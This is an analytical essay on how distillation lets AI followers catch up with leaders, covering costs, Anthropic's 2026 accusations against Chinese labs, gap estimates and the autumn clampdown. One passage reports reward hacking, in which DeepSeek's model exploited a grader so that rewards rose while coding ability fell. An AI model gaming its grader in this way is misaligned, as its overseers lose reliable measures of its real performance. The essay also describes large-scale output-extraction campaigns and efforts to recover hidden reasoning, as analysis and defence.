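Suppose a follower buys 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each from a teacher model priced at $10 per million tokens. It pays $40,000 for four billion tokens. If it throws away three answers for each one it keeps, it pays $160,000 to end up with 800,000. Lambert's institute used 20 billion tokens of such material for its Olmo 3 model, which would cost $200,000 at the same price. All these sums are small compared with the $5.6 million cost of the final training run for DeepSeek's V3.

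DeepSeek paid even less because it ran its own teacher model. By its account, creating the examples took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The reinforcement learning for R1 and its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, brought the total to $294,000. That is far below Mowshowitz's guess that turning V3 into R1 cost millions, though DeepSeek's figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments.

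An outside buyer probably gets less for its money. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) reports that providers such as OpenAI encrypt their models' reasoning and show buyers a summary at most, partly to prevent distillation. The buyer still pays for the hidden tokens. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers that were about equally accurate, and the one with shorter answers produced a weaker student. This suggests that much of the value lies in the reasoning, which a buyer can't see in full when the model is closed.

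Training on the examples also accounts for very little of the compute that goes into a student. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek's data takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, at six operations per parameter for each token. Scher's estimate for Qwen2.5-72B implies that Qwen2.5-32B took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, if it learned from as much text. That is nearly 2,000 times the compute for the distillation, and about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for R1 itself.

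Alibaba had already paid for almost all of the training behind DeepSeek's best student and had released the base model for free. Building the student from scratch would have cost far more than DeepSeek spent on it. Any developer can use a free base model, but a follower that needs a better one than those available has to train it.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, measured when a teacher model is worth using. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned by matching the probabilities the teachers gave every possible next token, without additional training on the correct next tokens.

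Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only when the student's training compute stayed below a limit, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had uses beyond training a single student. With enough data or compute, ordinary training did at least as well, so distillation helps most when the follower has little compute for the size of its model.

Distillation favours followers because they can use a teacher model that another company has already built. Suppose a teacher costs $100 million to build, and each student model costs $10 million to train with the teacher's help or $30 million without it. A company that needs only one student would spend $110 million if it built the teacher itself, compared with $30 million for ordinary training. Building the teacher would save money only if the company trained more than five students. A follower that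 rents another company's teacher would save nearly $20 million on its first student.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In the Apple experiments, students stopped improving and eventually got worse as their teachers got stronger, because they could no longer match the teachers' predictions closely. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap, and it depends on both the size of each model and how well it can learn. *CoT-Proxy* cites a similar result for today's form of distillation, in which small models learned poorly from the worked solutions of strong reasoning models. A follower with a weak base model may therefore gain little from the leader's newest model.

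The exact limits in the Apple study probably don't apply to a company buying answers through an API. The study's student models were small and learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training, whereas a follower usually gets only text and uses much of it after pre-training. But the argument that distillation lowers a follower's costs holds for any form of distillation, because someone else has paid to train the teacher.

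### How much followers depend on a teacher

Experts disagree about how much distillation explains the success of Chinese developers, several of which Anthropic has accused of distilling its models without permission. CNAS argues that distillation lets them make faster and larger gains than they could alone. Good examples give a model a better start in reinforcement learning, so it solves harder problems and learns more from them. The follower also saves its own chips for other work, because American data centres generate the teacher's answers.

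Lambert agrees about the chips in Interconnects, calling distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". Customers pay for what they use and don't have to invest in a large cluster. But he doubts that distillation is crucial, because the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning. In that training, a model has to learn from its own attempts, which the follower can't buy from the leader, and producing them takes most of the compute. He adds that training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse for no obvious reason, so using them well takes research too.

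R1-Zero supports Lambert's argument. DeepSeek trained it from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to R1's 79.8%. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, but it had learned to reason without a reasoning model as its teacher. The evidence is imperfect because V3's training data contained OpenAI answers and a lot of mathematics and code.

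R1-Zero succeeded where DeepSeek's small models had failed, probably because V3's base model could already solve some of the problems. At a 15.6% success rate, all 16 attempts at a question fail only 7% of the time. A teacher helps much more with a new kind of task at which the follower's model almost never succeeds. Strong followers can therefore do without a teacher where they are already fairly good, but may need one to get started in other areas.

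CNAS could reply that a teacher remains useful during reinforcement learning because it can grade the student's attempts. This is a good point for tasks whose answers have no simple check. But a student can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. When DeepSeek used a model to score helpfulness, the rewards kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems fell. A better grader should be harder to fool, but the follower would have to pay for it to read millions of attempts.

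CNAS also argues that Chinese companies in such a competitive market wouldn't invest in distillation if it weren't worth the expense. This is weak evidence that the benefit is large, because even a small improvement is worth buying when a useful dataset costs only tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

It also argues that China has fewer companies that hire experts to write training material, as Scale AI does for American developers. Chinese developers may depend on distillation for that reason. But they may have had little reason to pay experts while a model's answers were cheaper, in which case they could start hiring experts if they lost access to the model.

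A direct test would require training the same large model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely. The R1 experiments fit her view better for large developers than for small ones, which may have no other way to get a good reasoning model.

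### Can a student pass its teacher?

A developer can avoid training a student model on its teacher's mistakes by using only the teacher's correct answers. Suppose the teacher solves a problem 60% of the time. If the developer asks four times and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of getting at least one correct solution to train the student on.

DeepSeek did this while building R1. An intermediate version wrote the reasoning examples, and the researchers then trained V3's original base model on the selected answers and the other 200,000 examples. The new model scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 74.0% for the version that wrote the examples. The difference is only about one problem in 30, but the student did at least as well as its teacher. More reinforcement learning then raised the score to 79.8%.

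Some of the students in the Apple study also outperformed their teachers. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well from versions of Opus.

A follower can surpass its teacher model more easily than it can surpass the leader, because the leader can also select its model's best answers and may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. To get ahead of the leader, the follower has to improve faster through its own reinforcement learning, where the teacher's ability no longer limits it. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is economical, but that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

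### Why long tasks are harder to copy

The R1 experiment tested questions that a model answers in a single response. Nearly all of DeepSeek's examples were single exchanges, and the company did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate. Customers increasingly want agents that search, write code and use other programs over many steps. To teach these skills, a developer needs complete records of the teacher's actions and their results. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that these records are harder to collect than single answers.

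Errors add up over many steps for any model, but a student's mistake may also put it in a situation that the teacher's examples don't cover, which makes further mistakes more likely. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of learning from fixed examples.

*Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters that was trained on the work of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had to find information on the web. GPT-4.1 made steady progress, but the Qwen model kept repeating similar searches that didn't help. Developers often train a student model only on its teacher's successful attempts, so the student may see few examples of how to recover from a dead end. However, a model this small is a poor guide to what a large company's student could do.

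Other results are more encouraging for followers. *CoT-Proxy* reports that student models that reasoned well on single problems learned to handle long tasks from the teacher's actions alone. If this works for the strongest teachers, hiding a model's reasoning protects the leader less than the R1 results suggest. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) claims that an agent with 35 billion parameters can match trillion-parameter models. But the agent's developers first had to build an environment where it could practise with tools and have its work checked. They also trained a specialist teacher for each field, so they needed much more than another company's answers.

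Researchers are also trying to have the teacher model correct the student's own attempts at a task as they happen, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026). Because the teacher's advice covers the situations the student gets into, this should reduce the problem of unfamiliar situations, but it costs far more than buying finished answers.

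Suppose a student takes 100 steps and the teacher reads an average of 50,000 tokens of history before advising on each one. At $2 per million tokens read, the advice costs $10 per task, 200 times as much as a single 5,000-token answer at $10 per million. Ten thousand such tasks would cost $100,000, which a well-funded follower can easily afford. The follower will have more trouble finding enough chips to run the student through the tasks and building realistic environments for it to practise in.

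## The distillation campaigns of 2026 and the months they were worth

In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of training their models on answers from its Claude models, without permission and on a very large scale. Those answers may partly explain how Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier with far fewer chips. If so, a compute lead would last longer against a follower that had no access to the leader's models.

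### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic made the first accusation on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's response, to MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts that campaign at 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks.

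Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has the biggest figures. It names seven developers and gives counts for five, which add up to about 190 million exchanges between March and July.

| Disclosed | Developer | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
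| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April – 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May – July |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May – July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap by five weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The campaign appears to have sped up, from 640,000 exchanges a day in the June count to 1.6 million a day in the September one. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek produced 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of this growth may reflect better detection, because Anthropic was improving its tools for spotting such traffic over the same months.

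These counts all come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them against its logs. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses. It has long supported export controls on chips and wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

Other evidence supports the general accusation but does not confirm the numbers. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

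Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that Chinese companies and universities commonly train their models on American models' answers, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

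China's Commerce Ministry replied that the American government's accusations have no factual or legal basis, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). At a meeting in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their rapid progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

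The ministry's denial contradicts Anthropic's report, but the developers' denial doesn't necessarily, because a company could send Claude 20 million requests and still make most of its progress through its own work.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a student model learned. An agent that takes 100 steps to repair one program may need 100 exchanges to do it. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover 1.5 million tasks, about twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment. Some exchanges produced no new training material. Anthropic attributed over three million exchanges in one ten-day period to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up answers it had already collected.

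The scale strengthens CNAS's argument that Chinese companies wouldn't pay for distillation unless it worked. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens at $10 per million, they would have cost about $7.5 million at list price, more than the final training run of DeepSeek's V3. A company that spends that much probably expects more than a slight improvement. But Alibaba can easily afford that amount, and it may have paid less.

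### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI calculated its average gap of seven months from daily comparisons between 2023 and December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model's ECI score and counted back to the last day the best American model scored no higher. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. Since the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, this allowance shortens the measured gap by almost a month.

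The gap was widest, at 14 months, just before a Chinese model first beat the original GPT-4 in May 2024. It later narrowed to as little as four months. By mid-December 2025 it had grown to eight months, because no Chinese model had yet matched OpenAI's o3, released that April.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by about as much as Chinese models trail American ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. In autumn 2026 it put Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind.

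Epoch AI's averages all date models by public release. ChinaTalk would add two months to the American lead, bringing it from seven months to nine, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are one writer's personal estimate.

The release date is still the right one for studying distillation, because a follower needs access to a model to distill it. Anthropic reports no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public.

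### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how much longer the gap would be without distillation. ChinaTalk considers this the best estimate so far. IFP starts from the compute available to the top American and Chinese developers. By its count, the American developers have about 16 times as much, even including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. This ratio covers all the chips developers can use, not just those in a single training run.

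IFP then asks how long a lead that advantage should produce, given how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, and arrives at about 13 months. Put into the gap formula, those two numbers give the yearly growth in effective compute:

16 = G^(13/12), hence **G = 16^(12/13) ≈ 13**

That matches the growth rate of the field's largest training runs.

In the last step, IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. At 13-fold yearly growth, effective compute rises fourfold in that time, so by this estimate distillation is equivalent to having four times as much compute. A follower has to distill again for every new model, since the frontier has advanced by then.

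80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses the same 16-fold ratio and a current gap of six and a half months to argue that China couldn't keep up without American help. But it describes the ratio as the one between the two countries, which the AI Futures Project estimated to be only fivefold. A fivefold advantage would produce a lead of 7.5 months without any distillation, only a month more than the current gap, so the argument depends on which developers are compared.

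### How well the estimate holds up

Even among the top developers, differences in total chips may exaggerate differences in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5. That is 16 times its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking but only 4.4 times its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, although the two Chinese models had almost the same ECI score. Based on compute alone, GPT-5's lead would be 13 months over Kimi K2 Thinking and seven months over Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI rates its figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as speculative, so both ratios are uncertain.

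Faster growth in effective compute also shortens the lead from compute. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, effective compute grows 27-fold a year. The table shows how many months remain for distillation, or anything else that helps followers, under different assumptions.

| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead from compute alone | Months to explain if the real gap is 6.5 | Months to explain if it is 9 |
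|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13-fold | 13 months | 6.5 | 4 |
| 16 times | 27-fold | 10 months | 3.6 | 1 |
| 8 times | 13-fold | 9.7 months | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 times | 13-fold | 6.5 months | 0 | None |

The last column uses ChinaTalk's adjustment for unreleased models, which leaves only four months to attribute to distillation, even with IFP's own figures for compute and growth.

#### The R1 experiments as a yardstick

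ChinaTalk says that IFP based its 6.5-month figure on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments, in which distillation beat reinforcement learning by 26 percentage points on AIME 2024. Scores on that test were rising by about nine points a month at the time, from 9% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 80% for R1 in January 2025. At that pace, a 26-point gain takes about three months.

This conversion is crude because it uses one test from an unusually fast period, but it gives less than half of IFP's figure from the same experiments. The benefit also looks smaller for large models, since R1-Zero scored only two points below R1.

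Hindustan Times cites a more impressive result, in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's best model. But that compares the model before and after this training. A follower that couldn't train on a stronger model's outputs would have trained its model some other way, so the relevant comparison is with the score that other training would have produced.

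The R1 experiments may also understate the value of distillation in 2026. American companies now devote more than half of their compute to reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. More of a leading model's skill therefore comes from this expensive training, and a follower can acquire some of that skill from the model's answers without paying for the same training.

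#### Circular reasoning and double counting

IFP attributes a 13-month lead to compute and subtracts 6.5 months for distillation, which leaves 6.5 months, the same gap that 80,000 Hours reports. This match would be good evidence if the experiments alone had produced the distillation figure. But the experiments are compatible with a wide range of values, and the size of the gap was already known. If the known gap influenced the choice of figure, the match confirms nothing, and IFP is attributing to distillation everything that compute doesn't explain.

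Factors other than distillation could also account for those months. ChinaTalk lists cheaper training data, published methods, stolen secrets, smuggled chips and gossip at San Francisco house parties. It estimates that all the ways of learning from American developers are together worth a bit more than 6.5 months, and that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without them. Brookings also considers the distillation campaigns serious but says they don't fully explain how Chinese companies built such good models.

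One way to avoid circularity would be to apply the method to an earlier period. The 14-month gap in spring 2024 is close to what IFP would expect without distillation, and OpenAI hadn't yet released a reasoning model for anyone to copy. But Chinese developers had also started late, so two more years of hiring and practice would probably have closed part of the gap even without distillation. DeepSeek was still considering nuclear fusion and air taxis when ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to a source quoted by AI Under Heaven.

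Combining IFP's deduction for distillation with the faster catch-up rates would count distillation twice, because Scher's median of 16-fold a year already includes whatever followers learned from leaders' outputs. If a follower's training compute also grows 4.5-fold a year, its effective compute grows 72-fold a year and it makes up a 16-fold deficit in about eight months. Subtracting another 6.5 months for distillation would put it little more than a month behind, and no broad measure supports a gap that small. IFP avoids double counting as long as its 13-fold growth describes the leaders, who have no stronger rival to distill from.

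#### A second estimate, or the same one?

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington has estimated that the gap could "almost double" without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper gives the current gap as three to six months, so almost doubling it would add less than three to six months, compared with 6.5 months in IFP's result. It is unclear whether Khan drew on IFP's work or reached a similar ratio independently, so his figure should not be counted as a second confirmation.

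The strengths of Chinese models offer some separate evidence that distillation helped. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers have borrowed most in agentic coding and are closest to the Americans there. MiniMax's campaign, which made up most of the February total, focused on agentic coding, and Kimi K3 did better at coding than at advanced mathematics. But Chinese developers would have had good reasons to concentrate on coding even without Claude. It suits reinforcement learning because a program can test the results, and customers pay well for it.

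### The autumn clampdown as a test

Anthropic and OpenAI began tightening their defences in August 2026. Anthropic says the new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

Hindustan Times reports that the measures may cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue. If Anthropic accepts such a loss, it probably believes that distillation matters, although it also says it is worried about powerful models without safeguards. It doesn't expect the improvement to last, because distillers will look for ways around the new defences.

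Even a 90% reduction could leave a lot of data. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges over three months would fall to 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to three companies in February. A 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples in the R1 experiment. Anthropic says it achieved significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If the first million examples provide most of the benefit, followers will lose far less than 90% of the months they gained from distillation.

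The distilling labs also keep the answers they have already collected. Alibaba's came from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so it can still use them to train a model to do what those versions could do. The answers become less useful as frontier models improve.

#### How quickly the gap could widen

If IFP is right and the clampdown stops distillation completely, the gap should widen from 6.5 months towards 13. But even if Chinese progress stopped, the gap would grow by only one month per month. Counting from mid-August, it could reach at most 9.5 months by mid-November, and it couldn't reach 13 before about the start of March 2027.

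IFP's figures also imply that a Chinese developer without its teacher model would lose the equivalent of a fourfold increase in compute. If its own compute and methods kept improving 13-fold a year, it would gain 3.6-fold in six months, not quite enough to make up the loss, so a model trained without a teacher and released six months after its predecessor would be no better than that predecessor. If Chinese developers release clearly stronger models in early 2027 without access to American ones, distillation helped them less than IFP estimates.

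#### The evidence by November

In November, Tom's Hardware reported a projection that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as chip rules and defences against distillation took effect. The projection started from a gap of three to six months. The measured gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 was still six to seven months, in line with Epoch AI's long-run average, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, too early for the clampdown to have affected it much.

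The rankings are no clearer. Kimi K3 dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index between July and mid-September because several American developers released new models, according to The Korea Times. Such releases would lower any model's rank. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model with 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the 18-point gap can't be compared with the one in July.

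Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is having trouble with the new limits on visible reasoning. This is the most direct sign that the clampdown is working, but the report covers only one company and doesn't estimate the effect in months.

#### Chip rules that changed at the same time

That same autumn, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips in other Asian countries to Chinese companies. Zhipu delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. On 16 November, the US government announced further limits on chip sales, The Straits Times reported.

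IFP's 16-fold ratio includes rented chips, so losing access to them would raise it. If the ratio rose from 16 to 24, the gap would eventually grow by about two months even if distillation continued unchanged. A wider gap in 2027 could therefore result from either the loss of rented chips or a decline in distillation, and the national average can't distinguish between the two.

Comparing individual developers would be more informative. Chinese companies are subject to the same chip rules whether or not they relied heavily on Claude. If distillation was worth half a year, the companies that relied heavily on it should now lose ground to the others.

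### ByteDance stops distilling

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, could serve as a comparison. It isn't one of the seven developers that Anthropic named in September. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling any models other than ByteDance's own.

AI Under Heaven gives two accounts of Zhang's reasons. The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, and that it would let ByteDance keep narrowing the gap but make the leaders "difficult to truly surpass".

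Both reasons are consistent with distillation being useful. In the first account, Zhang gave up something useful to avoid sanctions, which the US Treasury Secretary threatened publicly in July. In the second, he accepted that distillation helps a follower get closer but objected to where it leads.

If the ban was effective and distillation is worth about six months, ByteDance's models trained after July should have fallen behind those of Alibaba and Moonshot, then partly caught up once the clampdown affected those two companies too. But ByteDance is among China's largest technology companies and may have stopped because it needed distillation least, which weakens the comparison. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some developers had distilled Claude "just to be fast" when they were short of chips and good data.

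Zhang's concern is an old one in Chinese AI. In 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned that China would always be a follower unless it became more original. AI Under Heaven compares the problem to the Soviet Union's attempts to copy American chips exactly, which kept Soviet industry permanently behind. The comparison is only partly fair, because Chinese developers have introduced important methods of their own, such as DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention.

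If Zhang is right, cutting off distillation may lengthen the American lead for a year or two and shorten it later. Chinese developers would have to build their own training environments and data, and would then no longer depend on American releases. Hindustan Times likewise suggests that American companies "may come to regret" closing off access. How likely this is depends on whether Chinese developers have enough chips for the experiments and reinforcement learning that would replace distillation.

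### Do followers slow down when leaders do?

If followers depend so much on leaders, a slowdown at the frontier should slow the followers too. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow its own development and probably keep its lead, even without an agreement with China.

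American companies could slow down by holding finished models back longer for safety testing. Suppose learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay each release by an extra six months. Chinese developers would then be learning from older models while American staff used newer ones. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true lead and perhaps widen it. But judging by public release dates, China would appear to be catching up, which could create political pressure to end the delay.

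#### Giving up compute

The other possibility is to limit the leaders' compute or methods. ChinaTalk expects this to reduce their lead less than one might think, because a lead shrinks slowly as the compute ratio falls.

IFP's estimate does not show whether distillation saves a follower a fixed 6.5 months or closes half of whatever lead exists. The two are equal only when the lead is 13 months. For any other lead, how much remains after distillation depends on which is right.

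| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation saves 6.5 months | Lead if it closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.7 months | 3.2 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.2 months |

ChinaTalk's optimism is easier to defend if distillation closes a share of the gap. That seems more realistic, since a student model gains less from a teacher model that is only slightly better.

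#### A slower leader in Gan's model

In Gan's model of catching up, the follower learns less from the leader as it gets closer. In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research moves it forward at about a fifth of the leader's pace, and learning from the leader closes a further 14% of the remaining gap each month. With the leader at full speed, the gap settles at just under six months, where the follower advances as much each month as the leader does.

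In this model, if the leader halves its pace, the follower eventually slows to half speed too, but the leader's lead shrinks to about 2.2 months of progress at the old pace, which now takes the leader 4.4 months. If the leader also restricts access, halving how much the follower can learn from it, the lead settles at twice that size, or nearly nine months at the new pace, which is longer in calendar time than before the slowdown.

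The water-skier comparison fails if the boat slows too much. Under Gan's assumptions, a leader that dropped below a fifth of its old pace would advance more slowly than the follower could through its own research, and would eventually lose its lead. If Chinese developers could manage half the leader's current pace alone, a leader that halved its speed would have no lasting lead.

They could plausibly manage more than a fifth. By one count of papers at a major conference, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many work outside China. But ChinaTalk argues that developers short of compute are unlikely to find better methods faster than the leaders.

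The follower's pace is also unlikely to stay fixed during a long slowdown. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and ByteDance has chosen to do without rivals' models. Followers can also increasingly use AI for research. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and study new model designs, so a follower could keep using the models it already has to speed up its work while the leader limits such use. These changes would matter little in a slowdown of a few months, but one lasting several years would give Chinese developers time to replace much of what they now learn from American models.
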